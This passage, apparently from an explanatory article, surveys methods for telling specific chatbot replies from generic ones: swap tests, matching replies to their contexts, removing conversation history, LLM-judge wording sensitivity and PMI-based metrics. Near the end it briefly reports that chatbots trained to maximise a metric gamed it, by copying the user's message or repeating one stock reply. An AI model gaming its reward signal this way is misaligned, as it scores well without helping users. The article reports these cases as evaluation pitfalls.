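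The two schemes define "generic" slightly differently. In the study by Dziri and colleagues, a chatbot discussing a film about the founding of Facebook asked, "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" This counted as generic because it told the user nothing new. Under the Google questions it would probably count as specific, since it makes little sense outside a conversation about Zuckerberg. A chatbot that asks many pointed questions would therefore look vague under the first scheme and specific under the second.

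Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels was 0.7, far above Meena's 0.30 for specificity. The annotators had practised on two batches of about 100 replies and received feedback on their mistakes, which may have helped. But their task was also different, and with so few generic replies in the set, most of their agreement must have been about whether the passage supported a claim. The 0.7 therefore doesn't show that training makes vagueness easy to recognise.

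### Asking a language model instead

Evaluators can now put the specificity question to an LLM judge, which is much cheaper than paying five people per reply. The judge's answer depends partly on how the question is phrased. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares five wordings of the instructions for each of a range of judging tasks. One task was to answer yes or no to whether a chatbot's reply was specific, for nearly 1,300 replies from four collections of conversations.

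The original wording was "Is the response specific to the context?" Another version replaced "specific" with "specific and tailored," and the other three contrasted a specific reply with a generic one, for example "Is the response specific to this particular context rather than being generic?" Each version also introduced the judge's role a little differently. Human annotators who compared the versions for each task generally thought they called for the same judgement.

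Five models acted as judges, with settings that removed nearly all randomness. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well each model agreed with itself across the five wordings. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the specificity question, kappa was 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.50 for Kimi-K2.5, 0.36 for GPT-oss-120B, 0.33 for Qwen3-VL and 0.23 for Llama 3.3, with an average of 0.39.

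When the models judged the same replies repeatedly with a fixed wording, kappa was 0.89, so randomness explains little of the drop. Ten human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions were also more consistent, with a kappa of 0.80, although that figure covers several tasks, not just specificity. The models were no less consistent on specificity than on similar questions, where they averaged 0.39 on whether a reply was interesting, 0.31 on whether it was understandable and 0.26 on its overall quality.

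One possible reason is that the wordings differ in ways a careful reader would notice. Subasic and colleagues, citing Grice, suggest that models respond to what extra words imply. If an instruction says "clear and easy to comprehend" where "understandable" would have done, a reader may infer a higher standard. "Specific and tailored" could raise the standard in the same way, and mentioning generic replies reminds the judge to look for them. A reply like "I love spicy food" after "Do you like spicy food?" might pass as specific to the context but fail as tailored to it. However, the researchers looked for features of wording that reliably improved agreement between models and found none.

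A kappa of 0.39 may overstate how much the wording matters in practice. Across all the yes-or-no questions, the original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. Kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely change, because it falls when nearly all replies get the same label. Suppose a judge calls 90% of replies specific under each of two wordings, and the wordings agree on 90% of replies. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Subasic and colleagues conclude that asking in several ways is hardly worth the cost for yes-or-no questions.

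That advice is reasonable for a rough estimate of how often a chatbot is specific, but less so for a close comparison between two chatbots. Stricter wording would lower the score of a chatbot with many borderline replies more than the score of one whose replies were clearly specific or clearly generic, and this could reverse a close ranking. The researchers didn't test for reversals on the specificity question. On other tasks, the share of comparisons in which the ranking changed ranged from zero, when judges scored the overall quality of everyday conversation, to 43%, when they scored factual answers. A cautious evaluator would use identical wording for both chatbots and repeat a close comparison with at least one other wording.

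The models in the study are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, but mainly to see whether the two gave similar scores, so the study doesn't show whether newer judges are less sensitive to wording on this question.

A judge that gives consistent answers across wordings may still be inaccurate, since one that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent. GenericBot can help catch this problem. Human raters found none of its replies specific, so an evaluator can mix "ok" and "I don't know" into the replies that the judge sees and reject any wording under which the judge often calls them specific. Replies from a bot that copies nouns would make a harder test, because a judge could recognize every "ok" as vague and still mistake a repeated noun for a specific answer.

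## Testing a reply against other conversations

Raters who label a reply specific or generic have to imagine the other conversations it might fit. In the swap test, the evaluator instead shows them the reply in several unrelated conversations and asks the same question about each one.

### How the swap test works

Raters first score a reply in its own context, say from 1 to 5. The evaluator then pairs the reply with $k$ other contexts, and raters score each of these pairs on the same scale. The calculation of context dependence is the same as in the tennis example:

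$$\text{context dependence} = s(r, c_0) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(r, c_i)$$

Here $s(r, c)$ is the average score of reply $r$ in context $c$, and $c_0$ is the reply's own context.

In this example with invented scores, two replies to the gardener with purple tomato seedlings are also scored against five other plant problems, including a drooping fern and pepper seedlings that have stopped growing. The numbered plan about light, water and gradual adjustment would probably win a preference vote. It scores 4.2 for the gardener and averages 3.9 for the other problems, so it gains only 0.3 from being in the right conversation. "Probably the cold soil" scores 4.0 for the gardener and 1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1 for the others. The 2.1 is for the peppers, where cold soil is at least possible. The reply averages 1.3 for the other problems, so it gains 2.7.

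A small gain isn't enough to show that a reply is vague. A nonsensical reply might score 1.2 in its own conversation and 1.1 in others, a gain of 0.1, so evaluators need to report the score in its own conversation too. The gain is also limited for a mediocre reply. If it scores 2.5 in its own conversation, it can't gain more than 1.5, however specific it is, because the lowest possible score is 1.

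No rater should see the same reply twice, because anyone who does will guess what the test is about. Raters who see mostly mismatched pairs may also rate anything that makes sense more generously, so it helps to mix in plenty of ordinary pairs.

A single reply's gain, meaning its average rating in its original conversation minus its average rating in other conversations, is hard to measure precisely. Suppose ratings of the same reply in the same context have a standard deviation of one point, five people rate the reply in its original context, and one person rates it in each of five other contexts. The gain then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5}$, or about 0.63, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.3 from one of 2.7, but not 1.0 from 1.8. The average gain over a few hundred replies is much more precise, so an evaluator comparing chatbots should spend money on more replies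 before adding more contexts per reply. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes a similar comparison using a language model's probabilities instead of people's ratings.

### Choosing the other conversations

The result depends heavily on which other contexts the evaluator picks. If the gardener's replies go into random conversations about films, tennis and job interviews, both fail badly:

| Reply | Own context | Random contexts | Other plant problems |
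|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered plan | 4.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| "Probably the cold soil" | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

With random contexts, the plan gains 3.0 and the diagnosis 2.9, so the plan looks slightly more specific, but mentioning plants was enough to produce its gain.

Researchers ran into this problem when they tested whether programs could pick the real reply to a message from a set of false ones. They usually drew the false replies at random from other conversations, as *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015) did for a large collection of technical-support chats. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2020) measured how easy that made the task. With random false replies, a simple program that only compared words picked the real reply out of four 67% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 46% when the false replies shared a content word with the real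 one, while guessing would score 25%. For example, in an item about taking a photo, the real reply was "Do I have to focus it?" and one false reply was "Do not lose your focus!"

Random draws also gave unstable results. Sato and colleagues built 100 random versions of their test and used each to rank ten chatbots. The correlation with the ranking by human raters ranged from 0.06 to 0.67. The false replies they chose gave 0.48, only slightly better than the random average of 0.43, and ten chatbots are too few to establish a difference that small. The instability matters more for a swap test. The two chatbots being compared should face the same set of other contexts, and the evaluator should check that a second set gives the same result.

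Harder examples made a much larger difference in *Speaker Sensitive Response Evaluation Model* (Bak and Oh, 2020). Bak and Oh trained an automatic scorer, SSREM, to pick out a Twitter user's real reply from among four false ones. One false reply came from a random other user. The other three came from the user who wrote the real reply: one from anywhere in that user's tweets, one from conversations with the same partner, and one from the same conversation. SSREM's scores had a correlation of 0.392 with human ratings of chatbot replies, compared with 0.088 for a version trained only on random false replies. Both versions could tell real replies from random ones, but the one trained on random replies could not tell a real reply from another line of the same conversation, presumably because it had learned to recognise topics.

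SSREM did worse on film dialogue, where its correlation was only 0.132, though the version trained on random replies reached only 0.009. A swap test, unlike SSREM, involves no training, but in both cases random mismatches are so easy to spot that they are little help in judging whether a reply answers its message.

Sato and colleagues had annotators remove any false reply that turned out to be acceptable, since "I don't know" often came up as a supposedly wrong answer to a question it fitted well. Removing such replies would ruin a swap test, because these accidental fits are what the evaluator wants to count.

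Other contexts can also be too similar. If another gardener asks why their tomato leaves have purple undersides, "Probably the cold soil" is a good answer to both gardeners, and that shouldn't count against it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) paired each instruction with the most similar one in the same dataset that was still below a similarity cutoff. They measured similarity using a model that represents text as lists of numbers. They then read the pairs and removed or modified those where one answer would serve for both instructions. An evaluator could do the same with user messages.

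The form of the message matters as well as the topic. "I don't know" fits most questions but hardly any statements, so it would look fairly specific if most of the other contexts were statements. A question should therefore be swapped with other questions, and a request for advice with other requests for advice.

### Moving feedback to the wrong paper

The largest published check of this kind, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to write comments on 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals and 1,709 submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 then extracted the criticisms from its comments and from the human reviews, and matched those that made the same point. On average, 30.85% of GPT-4's criticisms of a *Nature* paper matched one from a given human reviewer, compared with 39.23% for an ICLR paper.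 Two human reviewers agreed about as often.

That agreement could have come from stock criticisms, such as requests for more experiments. To check, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on one paper with human reviews of another. The two papers came from the same journal and broad scientific category for *Nature* papers, and from the same year for ICLR. The overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for *Nature* and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR.

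This study tested feedback on papers rather than dialogue, but its design also works for chatbot replies. The paper corresponds to the conversation, GPT-4's comments to the reply, and their overlap with human reviewers' comments to the rating. Comments that suited any paper would have kept most of their overlap score when moved to a different one.

ICLR feedback kept about a tenth of its overlap, and *Nature* feedback kept about a seventieth. One likely reason is that ICLR papers are all about machine learning, while "physical sciences" includes both superconductors and polymers. If so, the *Nature* figure is lower partly because the papers compared had less in common, and using papers on the same narrow subject would have been a stricter test for both.

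The check also misses vague comments that no human reviewer made, a limitation that ratings don't share. Such a comment matches nothing before or after the move, so it doesn't affect the drop. GPT-4 commented on the implications of research about seven times as often as people did, and some of those comments could well have suited any paper. The result therefore shows that the comments that matched a reviewer's were mostly specific to the paper. It is much weaker evidence about the comments that no reviewer made, which were about 42% of the total for *Nature* papers and 23% for ICLR papers.

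Of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, 33% found it less specific than many reviewers' comments but more specific than some, and 31% found it about as specific as reviewers' comments or more so. One complained that its reasons were "too vague and not domain specific." Liang and colleagues call the shortage of specific, actionable advice the most important limitation participants raised.

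### Guessing the conversation from the reply

The reverse test replaces ratings with a guess. A judge sees one reply and $N$ contexts, one of which is its own, and has to pick the right one. A perfectly vague reply gives the judge nothing to go on, so accuracy will be near $1/N$. The more usual task, which Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021), in *On the Use of Linguistic Features*, describe as next-utterance classification, gives a system one context and several replies. Here it is the other way round, and the judge can be a person or an LLM. (Some developers use related ideas in reward-model training, by shuffling prompts or teaching a decoder to recover the prompt from the reply.)

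Ten contexts is a reasonable number for human judges. With only two, a judge would match half of all vague replies to the right context by luck. Few people would read all of fifty contexts, although an LLM could.

Suppose an evaluator uses $N = 10$ and collects 200 replies from each of two chatbots. Judges place 124 of chatbot A's replies correctly (62%) and 90 of chatbot B's (45%). The standard error of the difference is

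$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The gap of 17 points is about 3.5 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller gap takes more replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 50% versus 60%, an evaluator would need about 385 replies from each chatbot, or usually somewhat fewer if both chatbots answer the same messages.

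Accuracy also puts a limit on how many replies are vague. If a share $v$ of replies are so vague that judges can only guess, and judges place all the others correctly, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - v) + \frac{v}{N}$$

This gives $v = 0.42$ for chatbot A and $v = 0.61$ for chatbot B. These are upper limits, because judges will also misplace some specific replies.

It takes several judges to reach a verdict on one reply. If ten judges each guessed independently which of ten contexts a reply came from, four or more would be right only about 1.3% of the time, so four correct answers are decent evidence that the reply contains a real clue. Three correct answers are weaker evidence, because three or more would be right about 7% of the time. But real judges don't guess independently. If the reply is "That's nice," most of them may pick the context with the best news, and so all be right or wrong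 together.

A bot that always gives the same reply makes a good control. Judges should match its replies to the right context 10% of the time. If they do much better, something other than the reply is revealing the answer. For example, the right context may appear too often at the top of the list, or it may be the only question among nine statements.

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz used two baseline bots when they studied automatic measures of dialogue quality. One always answered "I don't know," and the other gave a random human reply from another conversation. In a reverse test, where judges match a reply to its context, neither bot would beat chance, even though the second bot's replies are often quite specific. Letting judges answer "can't tell" would distinguish the bots, because judges would choose that option for the first and confidently pick the wrong context for the second.

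### Taking the earlier conversation away

The removal test examines the chatbot itself, whereas both tests so far start from a finished reply. The chatbot answers the same message twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without, and a judge who can see the whole conversation compares the answers. If removing the earlier conversation makes no difference, the chatbot may not have been using it.

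Older chatbots were often insensitive to the conversation history. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) altered the history in ten ways on four sets of conversations, for example by dropping turns, reordering them or shuffling the words. The common designs of the time were rarely sensitive to most of these changes. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) built on this finding by using altered histories to train a chatbot to depend more on the real one.

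Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, ran a removal test on modern models. They wanted to know how much history a chatbot needs, not how vague it is, but the design is the same. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections. Four models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message from the second round onwards, with the full history and with four reduced versions:

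- the user's earlier messages, plus a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply
- only the most recent exchange
- only the user's earlier messages
- nothing except the current message

GPT-5 then compared each answer generated from the reduced history with the one generated from the full history, choosing a winner or a tie for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgments and agreed with over 90% of them.

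Deleting the whole conversation history clearly hurt all four models, but shortening it often did no harm. With either summaries or only the last exchange, all four models stayed on topic about as well as with the full history, and three of the four did about as well on quality. "About as well" is a lenient standard here, since it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Keeping only the user's messages worked less well, with one model doing about as well as with the full history on quality and two on staying on topic.

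So these models do use the conversation, but mostly the recent part. The differences are also small because many messages didn't need any history. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the users' later messages, and 36.4% were new requests that made sense alone, such as asking how to call a function inside another function in Python. On a message like that, removing the history would hurt neither an excellent specific answer nor a vague one. If removing it lowered a chatbot's win rate by 30 points on the other messages and had no effect on these, the overall drop would be only 19 points.

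An evaluator testing for vagueness should therefore keep only messages that depend on what came before. One example from the study is "And does George like it too?" Without the history, a chatbot has to ask who George is, make something up, or say something general. If its answer with the history is no better than that, it has probably not used the conversation. The test is of little use on Chatbot Arena, where most votes follow a single exchange, so there is no history to remove.

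The comparison is complicated because a full history can also make answers worse. Huang and colleagues found that about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as old code or an invented fact. In one conversation about a method for training neural networks, most of the eight points in the answer written with the full history addressed the user's previous question. A chatbot that gains from the history on some messages and loses on others could show no overall gain, even if it ignores nothing.

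Giving the chatbot another user's history helps show whether its replies depend on the user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a language model to each user from examples of that user's context. Its output scored 34.08 on a measure of word overlap with the user's reference texts, against 33.06 for a model with no personalisation. When the researchers gave every user the examples of a different user, the score fell to 31.93. The differences are small, but a system that ignored its users would have scored the same with either set of examples.

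### Copied words, false details and inattentive judges

A reply that repeats the user's words does well on all three tests without containing anything useful. "So your tomato seedlings have gone purple underneath!" fits only one conversation, and a judge in a reverse test would immediately match it to that conversation. Automatic scorers also overrate such replies. When Bak and Oh submitted lines copied from the conversation as replies, an older scorer rated them 0.07 higher than the real replies on average, and SSREM still rated them 0.01 higher.

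Sharing words with a message is weak evidence that a reply responds to it. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz measured the share of a reply's content words that had a synonym in the context. In technical-support chats, the average was 0.31 for "I don't know", 0.33 for the real replies, and 0.15 for random human replies. "I don't know" probably scored high because people asking for technical help often use the word "know".

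Same-topic contexts help expose replies that copy a topic word, but not replies that copy the whole message, which will fail in every other conversation and so look specific. Only a low home score can expose those, so evaluators should make sure that raters don't give credit for an echo. Evaluators could make test items with the method from *Pneg* (2022), which asked GPT-3 for irrelevant replies that contained keywords from the conversation and put examples of such replies in the prompt. One example, for two people haggling over damaged goods, was "My car roof was not damaged in the accident." Raters or LLM judges who give such replies high home scores are responding to the shared words.

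Swapping also can't detect false details that fit the conversation, including invented facts about the user. If a chatbot tells the gardener that purple leaves mean too much phosphorus, when they actually suggest too little, the reply will score badly after other messages but may still score well after the gardener's. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a different check for invented facts about the user. An assistant receives a few facts about a user and then writes something personal, such as a dating profile or a letter of recommendation. An LLM judge lists every claim the text makes about the user and compares each with the facts the assistant had and with the user's full profile. A letter full of invented achievements would fail this check, even though a swap test would rate it as highly specific.

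The judge may also miss the mismatch. Zeng and colleagues built 134 test items in which one reply followed the user's instruction and the other, usually more polished, had been written for a similar instruction. GPT-4 chose the right reply 64.2% of the time with a plain prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Adding general rules, such as putting instruction-following ahead of other qualities, raised this to 78.7%. It rose to 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and its own answer before judging. The items were unusually hard because Zeng and colleagues had discarded those that most of their weaker judges got right. Current models may do much better.

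In a swap test, this kind of error makes specific replies look vague. Suppose a judge misses the mismatch in 30% of the other contexts and gives "Probably the cold soil" a 4.0 there instead of a 1.3. The reply's average across the other contexts rises to 2.1, and its gain drops from 2.7 to 1.9. The numbered plan's scores hardly change, because it was already getting 3.9. An evaluator can estimate the error rate beforehand by having a careful person confirm that a few dozen specific replies don't fit the contexts they've been placed in, then counting how many of them the judge gives a good score.

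## Measuring how much information a reply carries about its context

Swapping replies by hand takes several ratings for every reply. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) takes none, because it compares two probabilities that a language model can estimate. For a reply $r$ and a context $c$,

$$\text{PMI}(r; c) = \log_2 \frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r)}$$

$P(r \mid c)$ is the probability of the reply after this context, and $P(r)$ is its average probability across all contexts. Each doubling of the ratio $P(r \mid c)/P(r)$ adds one bit to the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If a reply is equally likely after every context, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0.

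Suppose, with invented numbers, that "That's nice" has a probability of 0.02 both after "I love tennis" and overall, so it carries 0 bits of information about the context. The Federer reply has a probability of 0.0001 after "I love tennis" and 0.0000001 overall. It is 1,000 times as likely after "I love tennis" as it is overall, so it carries about 10 bits. A chatbot that picked the more probable reply would say "That's nice," which is 200 times as likely as the Federer reply in this context. Ranking by PMI would put the Federer reply first.

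PMI can also be negative, meaning that the context makes a reply less likely than usual. *PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) gives the example of answering "My presentation was a disaster" with "Yeah, traffic was awful today."

The formula gives the same result with the reply and the context exchanged:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r)} = \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}$$

So 10 bits also means that someone who reads the Federer reply should consider "I love tennis" about 1,000 times as likely to be the message it answered as they did before reading it. This connects PMI to the test in which a judge guesses the conversation from the reply. With ten equally likely contexts, a reply can carry at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about its context.

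As in a swap test, the result depends on which other contexts are used for comparison. Suppose the numbered plan for the purple seedlings has a probability of 1 in a million after the gardener's message, 1 in a billion across all conversations and 0.8 in a million across questions about plants. Its PMI is 10 bits against all conversations but only 0.3 bits against other plant questions.

Adding "Let me know if you have any questions!" to a reply doesn't change its total PMI if that ending is equally likely whatever the user asked. But a long reply can score higher than a short, exact one because it contains many small amounts of information. Dividing PMI by the number of words removes that advantage and penalises padding.

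### Choosing replies by mutual information

Developers first used this idea to choose replies, not to evaluate them. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to everything. Just four stock strings made up 32% of their baseline chatbot's replies. They proposed choosing the reply with maximum mutual information (MMI), which means the highest value of

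$$\log P(r \mid c) - \lambda \log P(r)$$

This is ordinary likelihood when $\lambda = 0$ and PMI when $\lambda = 1$. In the tennis example, the Federer reply has the top score once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.43.

The penalty can also reward bad grammar, since garbled sentences have a low probability in any context, and Li and colleagues did get ungrammatical replies. Their other version of MMI generates several candidates by ordinary likelihood, then reranks them partly by how well each one predicts the user's message. DialoGPT's filter against bland replies uses the same kind of prediction. $P(c)$ is the same for every reply to a given message, so ranking replies by $P(c \mid r)$ alone gives the same order as ranking them by PMI.

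Human judges preferred the MMI replies, but the researchers had told them to favour replies that were more specific to the message. The result is therefore good evidence that MMI makes replies more specific, but it only weakly suggests that people like these replies more.

### How often "I don't know" beats the real reply

Khayrallah and Sedoc's Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ) compares a chatbot's length-adjusted score for "I don't know" with its score, adjusted the same way, for the reply a person actually gave. RUQ is the share of messages for which the person's reply scores higher. It isn't a form of PMI, because it doesn't divide by $P(r)$. A low RUQ means that plain likelihood often favours the stock reply, which is the mistake PMI is meant to correct.

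They trained chatbots on DailyDialog, a collection of about 80,000 turns of everyday conversation for English learners. They also trained on a version with the most generic replies filtered out. The table shows how often "I don't know" beat the real reply, before and after they tuned the training settings.

| Training data | Known messages, before | Known messages, after | New messages, before | New messages, after |
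|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 71.5% | 4.7% | 87.8% | 64.3% |
| Generic replies removed | 62.1% | 10.8% | 84.5% | 69.3% |

Before tuning, the chatbot usually ranked "I don't know" above even the replies in its training data. Tuning nearly eliminated this preference on messages from that data, and reduced it much more than filtering the data did. But on new messages, the tuned chatbot still ranked "I don't know" higher almost two thirds of the time.

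Memorisation probably explains part of the difference. The best settings turned off most dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and makes memorising harder. An evaluator who used only the training messages would overestimate the improvement. But a real reply to a new message is only one of many good answers, so we shouldn't expect any chatbot to give it a high probability every time.

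The change made little difference to human judgments. With all replies in the training data, tuning raised average coherence from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5 and interestingness from 2.6 to 2.7. In direct comparisons, judges preferred the tuned chatbot 36.5% of the time and the untuned one 36.3%, with the rest ties. RUQ compares the probabilities a model assigns to "I don't know" and to the reference reply. A chatbot can score badly on it without often saying "I don't know," because other replies may be more likely than either.

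### Adding PMI to an existing metric

FED, an automatic metric from 2020, gives a language model the conversation and the reply, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to different follow-up comments. If "That's really interesting!" is more likely than "That's really boring," the reply counts as interesting. But FED treats the conversation and the reply as a single block of text, so a dull reply might score higher if the conversation before it was interesting.

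Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, tried to isolate the connection between the two. Conditional PMI, or C-PMI, measures how strongly the earlier conversation $c$ and the reply $r$ go together, given a follow-up comment $h$:

$$\text{C-PMI}(c, r \mid h) = \log \frac{P(c, r, h)\,P(h)}{P(c, h)\,P(r, h)}$$

They replaced FED's likelihoods with this quantity and kept everything else the same. On 455 human-rated replies, mostly from Meena and Mitsuku, the correlation with specificity ratings rose from 0.23 to 0.29, and the correlation with interestingness ratings rose from 0.33 to 0.48. The correlation with relevance ratings stayed at about 0.13, which is surprising because the quantity measures how a reply relates to the conversation.

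C-PMI also loses a useful feature of PMI, which is that a reply unrelated to the conversation scores 0. Ren and colleagues average each log-probability over the number of words, and these averages don't combine into a true ratio of probabilities, so an unrelated reply may not score 0. Evaluators can still use C-PMI to rank replies, but no fixed value marks a reply as vague.

### Learning PMI from shuffled conversations

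A language model assigns probabilities to exact wordings, and these tend to be higher for short replies than for longer ones with the same meaning. PMIScore, a method from Guo and colleagues, avoids using these probabilities directly and instead trains a small network on real and shuffled conversations.

They start with true pairs, each a context with the reply it received, and make shuffled pairs by giving contexts replies from elsewhere. A language model then reads each pair, along with an instruction to evaluate the reply's relevance. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the researchers take its internal representation of the pair, a list of numbers called an embedding, and feed it to a small network that produces a single score $s$. Training adjusts only this small network, to minimise the loss

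$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[s] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{s}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. The first term rewards high scores for true pairs, and the second penalises high scores for shuffled ones.

To see why the best score is PMI, take one combination of context and reply. It appears among the true pairs with probability $P(c, r)$ and among the shuffled pairs with probability $P(c)P(r)$, so it adds $-P(c,r)\,s + P(c)P(r)\,e^{s}$ to the loss. This is lowest where its derivative with respect to $s$ is zero:

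$$e^{s} = \frac{P(c, r)}{P(c)\,P(r)}, \qquad s = \ln \frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r)}$$

The Federer reply appears with "I love tennis" 1,000 times as often in true pairs as in shuffled ones, so its best score is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats (units of natural logarithms), which is the same as the 10 bits. "That's nice" appears with "I love tennis" equally often in true and shuffled pairs, so its best score is 0. The proof assumes unlimited data and embeddings that capture the meaning of each pair, so a real scorer only approximates PMI.

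The first test used artificial data with a known PMI. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 contexts and 20 replies, decided how often each combination should occur, and had a language model paraphrase the 5,000 pairs they sampled. The second test used English and Chinese conversations from DSTC-11, a dialogue research competition, with 3,000 true pairs for training in each language.

They compared PMIScore with two other ways of training the same network (MINE and InfoNCE), an older statistical method (KDE), and prompting a language model to rate engagement (MEEP). The table gives results with Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six language models they tried. The errors are mean squared errors on the artificial data. "True reply ranked higher" is how often a true reply outscored a false one in the English conversations, and the last two columns give the correlation with human ratings of relevance.

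| Method | Error, replies grouped by topic | Error, replies unrelated to context | True reply ranked higher | Relevance, English | Relevance, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.34 | 0.25 | 95.2% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 5.93 | 94.7% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| InfoNCE | 0.70 | 3.55 | 95.2% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| KDE | 2.53 | 4.73 | 92.6% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| MEEP | 2.79 | 1.25 | 79.8% | 0.17 | 0.22 |

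The second error column matters most for detecting vagueness. Each reply in that dataset is equally likely after every context, so every reply should score 0. PMIScore was typically off by about 0.5 nats (0.7 bits), and MINE by 2.4 nats. On the real conversations, PMIScore was slightly better than MINE at ranking true replies and at matching human ratings, but only the first lead was larger than the variation between runs. MEEP's prompts went to the same small models, so its poor results are weak evidence about the best LLM judges of late 2026.

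The DSTC-11 test doesn't show whether PMIScore can detect vague replies in real conversations, because the human raters judged relevance and could reasonably call "That's nice" relevant. A more direct test would be to take a bot that always gives the same reply, score that reply after many different messages, and check that the scores stay close to 0.

### Asking a language model for the probabilities

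Many commercial models don't output the probabilities they assign to words. Woodrow and Piech (2026) tested in *PromptNCE* whether a language model can estimate pointwise mutual information (PMI) when someone asks it for the probabilities.

The prompt for $P(y \mid x)$ lists a few possible answers plus "other," and the model divides the probability among them. Without "other," the listed answers would receive all the probability and look too likely. The model estimates how common an answer is overall from a separate prompt that includes a few examples from the dataset.

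One test compared Claude Sonnet 4's estimates of pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the true values from a word-association experiment. When people saw "shove," 94% of them answered "push," which made up only 0.05% of answers to all words, so the pair's PMI is about 10.9 bits. The model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values. This rose to 0.88 when the researchers replaced its guesses about overall frequency with the real figures. The model's main weakness was therefore judging how common each answer was overall. The same was true, to a lesser extent, when it estimated PMI for emotion labels on Reddit comments.

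An evaluator comparing two replies to the same message can avoid this problem by estimating $P(c \mid r)$ for each one, because $P(c)$ is the same for both and cancels out.

Woodrow and Piech made a comparison of this kind with summaries of 100 programming students. Each student had one summary by an expert teacher and a generic one that could describe anyone. A summary counted as better if it made it easier to pick out the student's own code from a pool. PromptNCE rated the expert's summary higher 88% of the time with code the teacher had seen and 73.5% of the time with later code. GEM, which reads probabilities directly from a language model, usually rated the generic summary higher, and rated the expert's higher only 27% and 18% of the time, respectively.

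GEM used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and this weaker model may explain some of the difference. Still, the result shows that a score designed to measure mutual information can favour vague text in practice. Evaluators should test any such score on replies they know are generic.

### Copying the user's message

PMI measures how much information a reply contains about its context, and a reply that copies the context contains nearly all of it. This contradicts Guo and colleagues' argument that PMI penalises such a reply because it adds no new information.

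Suppose that one message in a million is "My tomato seedlings have gone purple underneath," and that one person in 10,000 repeats whatever they have just heard. If nobody gives this sentence as a reply for any other reason, then

$$\frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r)} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{(1/10{,}000) \times (1/1{,}000{,}000)} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

The copy carries about 20 bits, and no other reply to this message could carry more. People rarely copy, but that doesn't affect the score because the rate of copying cancels out. A copy can score low only if the same sentence is a common reply to other messages. For example, "I love tennis" is a normal answer to "What do you do for fun?", and people may be less likely to say it just after someone else has.

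The experimental results are mostly consistent with the definition. Although Guo and colleagues didn't report scores for copied replies, Zhang and colleagues had already tried training their chatbot, DialoGPT, to maximise $P(c \mid r)$. The reward rose steadily, but the chatbot ended up just repeating the user's message.

*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) describes a similar experiment with a range of learned metrics. The researchers trained Blenderbot, a Facebook chatbot, to maximize its score on each one. It typically learned one of three degenerate strategies, which included copying parts of the conversation and giving the same reply every time. These metrics weren't designed to estimate PMI, so the results are weaker evidence about PMI itself, but they do show that some scorers can reward stock replies as well as copies.

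PMIScore might still give copies a low score because of its training data. Some of the false replies it trains on are other lines from the same conversation, which may include lines already in the context. Training on these could teach the network to mark down repetition, though its scores would then no longer be exact estimates of PMI. An evaluator can test this by scoring a bot that repeats the user's last message. If the bot's replies score higher than good replies, the evaluator needs a separate check for copying.

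### Why rare words are not enough

A simpler approach is to ignore the context and measure only how rare a reply is, which in terms of PMI means using only $P(r)$. Rarity sets an upper limit on PMI, since $P(r \mid c)$ can't exceed 1. "That's nice," with an overall probability of 0.02, can never carry more than 5.6 bits. But a rare reply can carry no information about its context. For example, a sentence about medieval Bulgarian coins is rare, but it would be equally out of place after nearly any message.

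Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Control the Specificity in Neural Response Generation*, tried two measures of rarity on 3.8 million exchanges from the Chinese social network Weibo. The first gives a whole reply the value

$$\frac{\log(1 + N)}{f}$$

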